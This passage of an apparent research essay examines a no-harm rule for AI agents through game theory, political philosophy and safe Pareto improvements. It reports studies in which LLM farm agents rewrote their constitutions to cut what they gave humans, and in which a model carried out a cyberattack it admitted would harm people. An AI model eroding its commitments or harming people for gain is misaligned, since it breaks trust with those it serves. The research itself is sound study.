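Each agent does better by defecting at noon, whatever the other does. If both defect, the operator records DD as the status quo, and the agents then move to CC under the no-harm rule. They lose only what they give up while both are defecting. But if only Row's developer knows about the recording, Row keeps 4 and Column stays at 1. An operator that knows the payoffs can avoid the problem by naming CC as the status quo in advance.

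Developers may also misreport the fallback. In Chicken, another name for the hawk-dove game, players dare or swerve instead of playing hawk or dove. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player has a reason to claim that it would have dared and the other would have swerved. So if the players are trying to agree on an improvement over what would have happened anyway, neither can rely on the other's account of what would have happened.

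*Negative Voters* (Lockwood and Rockey, 2015) models similar behaviour in elections. It assumes that voters judge policies against the status quo and care more about losses than gains. In the model, both parties propose keeping the status quo when it lies in certain positions. Parties also manipulate the status quo in advance to help themselves later.

A reference point that carries over from one game to the next can also discourage generosity. Suppose Row has spare capacity this week and could lend it to Column, raising Column's payoff from 2 to 3. If the result becomes next week's reference point, the rule forbids Row from taking the capacity back without compensating Column, so Row may prefer not to lend it. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study politicians in a similar position, whose agreement today becomes tomorrow's status quo. Under some conditions, a politician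 who controls the agenda moves policy less far than they could.

### What would be a fair starting point?

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail do not argue for one reference point over another. Political philosophers have had to, because theories of property and the social contract also need a baseline for judging gains and losses.

Nozick considered how people could come to own things that nobody owned before. He adapted a condition from John Locke, usually called the Lockean proviso, that claiming something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Under this condition, a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But someone who invents a drug may sell it at a high price, because without the inventor the drug would not exist.

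If everyone could use the server freely, both agents would presumably defect and get 2 each. Column's position at CD would then fail Nozick's test, since it leaves Row with 1. If the agents started from DD instead, they would end up at CC. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the proviso is too easy to satisfy, because it ignores how well others would have done if they had claimed the thing first or if everyone had owned it jointly.

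In David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), one person makes another worse off if the other would have been better off in the first person's absence. By this test, walking past a drowning stranger does not make them worse off, since they would have drowned anyway, but pushing them into the water does. Gauthier held that people should not enter a bargain with gains they made by leaving others worse off in this sense.

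The comparison with absence is harder to apply when two parties need the same thing. If each agent would get 5 with the server to itself, no outcome leaves both as well off as they would be without the other. A strict ban on leaving the other agent worse off than that would create the same problem as a benchmark that nobody can reach. Gauthier allowed people to worsen another's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own. That exception lets both agents use the server, but it doesn't settle how they should share it.

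The economist James Buchanan rejected the search for an ideal starting point. "We start from here, from where we are", he wrote in the preface to *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Since nobody can change a society's past, the practical task is to find reforms that benefit everyone, or nearly everyone. According to Liberty Fund (2013), a reformer who follows Buchanan has to treat each proposal as a hypothesis that fails if others do not agree to it. The reformer must also be ready to compensate the losers, and it is not enough that the winners could afford to.

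According to Econlib, Buchanan held that people continually renegotiate the social contract, so a status quo lasts only if it stays in line with what each person could expect from a new negotiation. At CD, Row gets 1 but could get 2 if cooperation broke down, which would normally give Column a reason to offer Row more. The no-harm rule removes that reason, because Row may not settle at DD. The rule therefore protects the status quo more firmly than Buchanan did.

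The main objection to using the status quo as the baseline is that it protects the results of past injustice. Critics have argued that, on Buchanan's view, abolishing slavery would have required the slaveowners' consent. In the 1830s, Britain paid its slaveowners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Such compensation makes a change acceptable to those who benefit from an injustice, but it also treats their gains as rightfully theirs.

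Gauthier also raised a practical objection. If masters offered to free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving them, the slaves would gain by accepting, but once free they would have no reason to keep a promise they had made only because of the coercion. Buchanan disagreed about the incentives, arguing in the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* that self-interest tempts people to break favourable and unfavourable rules alike, so only their ethical attitudes can make them more likely to keep one kind than the other.

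Buchanan's approach is easier to apply to AI agents because an operator can observe the status quo but would have to estimate what would have happened in an agent's absence. That is a good reason to start from the status quo when the agents are new and none has yet gained at another's expense. If one of them has already taken over the server, an earlier state or free use by everyone would be a fairer baseline.

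### Safe Pareto improvements

In some games, the parties can all gain without agreeing on a starting point. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert with an army. If both representatives demand it, the countries fight a devastating war. The game has several equilibria, so the countries cannot predict what their representatives will do.

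The countries can still improve on the result by changing their instructions. They tell the representatives to leave the army at home and to treat conflicting peaceful demands as being as bad as a war. The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. But if both demand the desert, no war follows. The payoffs below are those of the countries, with Aliceland's first.

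| Who demands the desert | Default instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. The baseline is whatever the representatives would have done by default. Nobody has to know what result that would have led to, because the new instructions leave each possible result unchanged or make it better for both countries. For example, if each representative would independently make a demand with probability 1/4, the chance of war is 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, since an army would defeat an unarmed opponent.

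The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse for them than some alternative whatever the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a representative who knows that the war is only pretend may take more risks.

Requiring an improvement to be safe also rules out some attractive deals. In another of their examples, the representatives may reach (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and could agree on (3, 3). The agreement would give both sides more on average, but it is not safe, because whoever would have got 4 ends up with 3. Like the no-harm rule, a safe Pareto improvement protects each side's payoff in every case, even when that means a lower average.

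A safe Pareto improvement also leaves the balance of power as it was. If Aliceland's representative always demands the desert and Bobbesia's always gives way, the new instructions change nothing. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni counts this as a strength because the parties do not have to agree on what is fair. But for the same reason, a safe Pareto improvement cannot correct an unfair default.

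The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an extra option that gives Aliceland the desert peacefully whenever both countries demand it. Aliceland would prefer this to the original plan, but Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a country can accept whatever improvement the other side insists on and still do no worse than by default. In this case, Bobbesia would at least avoid a war.

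### Work on safe improvements in 2025 and 2026

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone who decides which game other people will play, a position close to a developer's. Whether two players would do better in Chicken or in a trivial game that pays each $5 depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe improvement lets the designer choose between some pairs of games without predicting how people would play them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that others can check after play.

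Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments. The players first write down their choices in a symbolic game, then take real actions and make payments according to a schedule they have committed to. Sometimes only one player can gain, as in their version of Chicken. The payoffs there are (−9, −9) if both dare, (6, 1) if only the first player dares, (1, 5) if only the second does, and (3, 3) if neither does. The best schedule changes these to (−6, −9), (6, 1), (2, 5) and (3.6, 3), so the second player gains nothing.

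This happens because (6, 1) already has the highest possible total, so it has to stay fixed. To keep the structure of the game, the schedule may only stretch or shrink each player's payoffs and shift them by a constant. The second player's payoff of 1 lies between its worst, −9, and its best, 5. If 1 stays fixed, stretching raises the 5 but lowers the −9, and shrinking raises the −9 but lowers the 5. The first player's 6 is its best payoff, so the schedule can raise all its other payoffs toward 6.

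In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements more common and larger. But they tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

Safe improvements can also tempt people to distort the default. If a clash of demands no longer leads to war, a party may start by demanding more. DiGiovanni argues that others will therefore join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. One proposed test is whether an agent would have made the same demands if the other side had not taken part. An agent can pass this test and still demand more than it otherwise would. For example, it might demand 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether a stricter test is needed.

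Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a related method with language models. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed. But Bob is still exposed to extortion, just as Row is at a disadvantage when play starts at CD.

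They tested whether agents responded to both kinds of threat in the same way across 101 scenarios. Explaining the surrogate goal in the instructions worked much less well than training the model further on examples or using a three-step method. In the three-step method, a model recognized the substitute threat, translated it into the ordinary one and then responded to the translation. The model that made the final decision was not given the information that the threat was harmless to Bob, so this could not make its response bolder. This method also had the fewest unwanted effects on other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so they are weak evidence about how well training would work on current agents.

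## Whether people and AI agents keep to a no-harm rule

The theorem assumes that every player follows the no-harm rule, looks ahead to the end of play and picks the best option the rule allows. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail also assume that this is common knowledge, meaning each player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. They accept that the rule may fail in practice, because people may believe in a free-for-all kind of liberty or because the rule may demand too much thought.

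### How far ahead the players must look

If the repetition limit k is 1, each player may choose each of its own actions at most once at each outcome. The number of non-passing choices in a game is therefore at most the number of outcomes times the players' total number of actions. Two agents with two actions each have four outcomes and four actions in total, so they can make at most 4 × 4 = 16 such choices.

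| Agents | Actions each | Outcomes | Most choices other than passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 48 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

Passes make the game even longer. If ten agents take turns in a fixed order, up to nine can pass before one moves or stays, so a game could last about 200,000 turns.

Actual play may be much shorter than this. In the prisoner's dilemma, play took four turns to get from DD to CC. But to choose well on those four turns, the players must know what would happen on turns that play never reaches, and that depends on which choices they have already used up. For two agents there are at most 2^16 = 65,536 combinations of used and unused choices, which a computer can easily search. For ten agents the maximum is 2^20,480, a number with more than 6,000 digits. A better method might avoid most of this work, but the only one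 Hargreaves Heap and Ismail mention is working backwards from the end.

Resetting the count of repeated choices closes the gap in the proof for three or more players, but it makes the burden heavier. The maximum number of choices other than passing rises from 16 to 64 for two agents, and from 20,480 to about 21 million for ten.

Finding an efficient outcome is much easier than working out how the players would reach one. A program that knows the payoffs of all ten agents can discard any of the 1,024 outcomes that leave an agent worse off than at the starting point, then pick the remaining one with the highest total payoff. That outcome is efficient, because any outcome that made some agent better off and none worse off would also have passed the test and had a higher total. But a central planner makes this choice, and ten agents that each pursued their own payoff within the rule might end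 up at a different efficient outcome.

### When one agent ignores the rule

When both players in the prisoner's dilemma follow the rule, choose at the same time and take mutual defection (DD) as the reference point, mutual cooperation (CC) and DD are both equilibria. If only Row follows the rule, Column defects whatever Row does, and Row's best allowed reply is to defect too, so DD is the only equilibrium.

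A stricter standard leaves Row worse off. Under a fixed benchmark of 2.5, which allows only cooperation, Row must cooperate even when Column ignores the rule and defects. Column then gets 4 and Row gets 1.

Taking turns helps a good deal. Suppose play starts at DD, Row goes first, and both agents know that Row follows the rule and Column does not. If Row cooperated first, Column would stay at CD, which would become the reference point. The rule would then stop Row from settling at DD, because Column would lose 2. So Row passes. Column can now safely cooperate, because the rule forbids Row from staying at DC, where Column gets 1, and Row moves on to CC. If Column then tried to take 4 by moving to CD, Row would go back to DD before Column could stay. Column therefore does best by staying at CC, and both get 3.

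In this game, then, one agent that reliably follows the rule is enough, if the other agent knows that it does. No theorem extends this result to other games, where one agent that ignores the rule may deprive everyone else of their guaranteed minimum.

Two agents that both follow the rule can also stay at DD because each doubts that the other follows it. An agent that cooperates first gets 3 if the other follows the rule and 1 if it does not. If the agent thinks the other follows the rule with probability p, cooperating first is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average, compared with 2 for settling at DD. The agent will take the risk only if p is above one half.

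### Evidence from people

In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Game theorists have usually asked why anyone cooperates at all. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail instead ask why so many subjects from liberal societies, which rest on a principle against harming others, behave selfishly. They note Amadae's answer that game theory itself has spread a form of liberalism that leaves out this principle.

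Another possible answer is that selfish subjects often do not break the rule. Many of these experiments use a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose four players have 10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. Each player ends with 10 if nobody pays in, and with 20 if everyone pays in everything. If one player pays nothing while the others pay 10 each, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. The others get 5 less than if everyone had paid in, but still 5 more than if nobody had. So if the baseline is that nobody pays in, the free rider has harmed no one. Selfish choices in such experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether people accept a no-harm rule, unless we know which baseline the subjects have in mind.

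Jonathan Baron's studies of the do-no-harm principle are closer to the question. In *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, Baron and Jurney (1993) asked people about hypothetical reforms, such as prohibitive laws and binding agreements to solve social dilemmas. Some subjects said they would not support a reform even though they agreed it would improve matters. They explained that it would harm some group while helping many others, take away a choice people ought to have, or distribute benefits and burdens unfairly. In *Blind justice*, Baron (1995) writes that people are reluctant to harm some in order to help others, even when the help would outweigh the harm.

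The no-harm rule leads to similar refusals. In an earlier game, for example, it blocked the change from (1, 4) to (4, 3). Baron's findings suggest that many people would recognize the reasoning behind the rule and would also measure losses from the status quo.

These findings are weaker evidence of whether people would follow the rule. The subjects judged policies in imaginary cases, where they had nothing to gain by supporting a harmful reform, but the rule matters most when an agent could gain by harming someone. Two of the three reasons that Baron and Jurney report, lost choices and unfair shares, are not part of the rule. Someone who rejects a reform as unfair might also reject CD as a stopping point, although the rule protects CD when play starts there.

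### Written rules in a population of AI agents

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether AI agents keep to written principles when doing so is costly. The simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each farm is run by an agent that uses OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna and has a short written constitution. Each of the 100 rounds goes as follows.

1. Each agent chooses which of two kinds of seed to plant.
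2. The simulation pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. The agents see information about each other's constitutions, and if both agree to trade, they make beer.
3. Each agent decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. Forty farms die, and the more an agent has invested, the likelier it is to win the farms that replace them. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution.
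5. Each agent revises its constitution in light of the round. With a probability of 25 percent, the model also rewrites one principle from scratch.

Giving beer to humans slows a farm's growth, so selection works against generous agents. Chassang compared four starting constitutions. All four told agents to give humans at least half their beer, but the last included an exception.

- Altruists trade with anyone.
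- Altruistic enforcers refuse partners who do not commit to giving humans at least 40 percent.
- Norm enforcers also refuse partners who are not selective about their own partners in the same way.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers have the same restrictions, but relax them when the average share given to humans in the last round was below 40 percent. They also give only 30 percent when their partner does not commit to sharing.

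The table shows averages over ten runs for each constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

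The share given to humans fell under every constitution. Under the first three, it was down to about 6 percent by the last 20 rounds. Under the pragmatic version, it stayed higher than with either kind of enforcer throughout. Agents usually weakened their commitment to humans, added conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about growth and seeds. They rarely dropped it all at once. Refusing trades was meant to protect their generosity, but agents kept refusing them after the generosity had faded.

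Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave humans about a quarter more beer than either, though with ten runs each the evidence for that difference is only moderate. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

Chassang's mathematical model explains why strict enforcement fails. Suppose a fraction u of the farms are selfish, and the rest give a share s of their beer to humans and trade only with one another. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests everything, so its expected investment is u. An enforcer's is (1 − s)(1 − u). If s is one half, selfish farms grow faster as soon as they make up more than a third of the population. With N farms and very rare changes of type, the long-run share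 of enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

For ten farms and s = ½, that is 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. In the model, pragmatic enforcers avoid this by giving nothing and trading with everyone while they are a minority, so they never grow more slowly than selfish farms.

The constitutions contain no rule against leaving others worse off than at a reference point, so the simulation does not test a no-harm rule. But it shows that agents can weaken a rule that makes them forgo gains when they may rewrite it and the fastest-growing agents spread. A no-harm rule makes agents forgo gains whenever harming someone would benefit them, so agents in Chassang's setting would probably weaken it too. The simulation can't be used to estimate how fast this would happen elsewhere, because Chassang deliberately chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to save computing costs. A developer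 could also prevent agents from rewriting the rule, although customers might still prefer agents without it.

Agents that enforce the no-harm rule by refusing to trade with rule-breakers may break the rule themselves. If the baseline is an existing trading relationship, an agent that stops trading leaves its partner worse off, even if the partner has broken the rule. If the baseline is a world without trade, refusing harms nobody. A developer who wants agents to shun rule-breakers would need a no-trade baseline or an explicit exception to the rule.

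The agents also have to recognize rule-breakers. Chassang assumes they can observe one another's constitutions, but notes that it may be hard to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every important decision. The same difficulty applies to the theorem's assumption of common knowledge.

### Language models in social dilemmas

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes MoralSim, an experiment in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in morally charged settings, such as deciding whether to help pay for the protection of users. GPT-4o-mini made the morally correct choice most often and Qwen3-235B-A22B least often, but no model made it consistently when its incentives favored a different choice. This suggests that a moral setting alone does not bind a model as a side-constraint would. However, MoralSim measured whether models contributed to a moral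 cause, and a model can refuse to contribute without making anyone worse off than before.

Better reasoning does not necessarily make agents more cooperative. *The AI in the Mirror* also describes an experiment from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which seven models played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often defected, while the others mostly cooperated. These models are now old, but the result fits the theory that selfish players who reason backwards from a known last round will contribute nothing in any round. The agents were under no ban on harm, which might have changed this.

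Developers also cannot assume that language models will behave like the people in earlier experiments. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, every model playing the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more often than people, who cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time, or never cooperated. In a public goods game, where people's contributions usually decline, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less. A model that always cooperates looks as if it follows a no-harm rule, but it may just be generous, in which case it would also give up gains that the rule lets it keep.

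Researchers can also ask models for moral judgements. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) has GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the actions of players in three-player games, sometimes after giving them moral guidance. Such a study can show whether models recognize the conduct that a rule condemns, but not whether they would avoid it themselves. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often carried out a cyberattack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A developer who wants to know whether an agent follows a no-harm rule therefore has to watch what it does when it could gain from causing harm.

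Little research has examined whether AI agents in groups keep to human values. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had paid far more attention to whether the agents complete their tasks. None of the experiments described here gave agents a rule against leaving others worse off than a stated baseline.

A direct test would be simple to run with people or AI agents in the prisoner's dilemma. The players would take turns under the no-harm rule, and the experimenter would vary the starting outcome but not the payoffs. From DD, players who follow the rule and look ahead should reach CC. From CD, a Column player who does no more than the rule requires should keep a payoff of 4, while a generous one might move to CC and give Row 3. The experimenter could then free one player from the rule and tell both players. From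 DD, they should still reach CC if they take turns, but both should defect if they choose at the same time.
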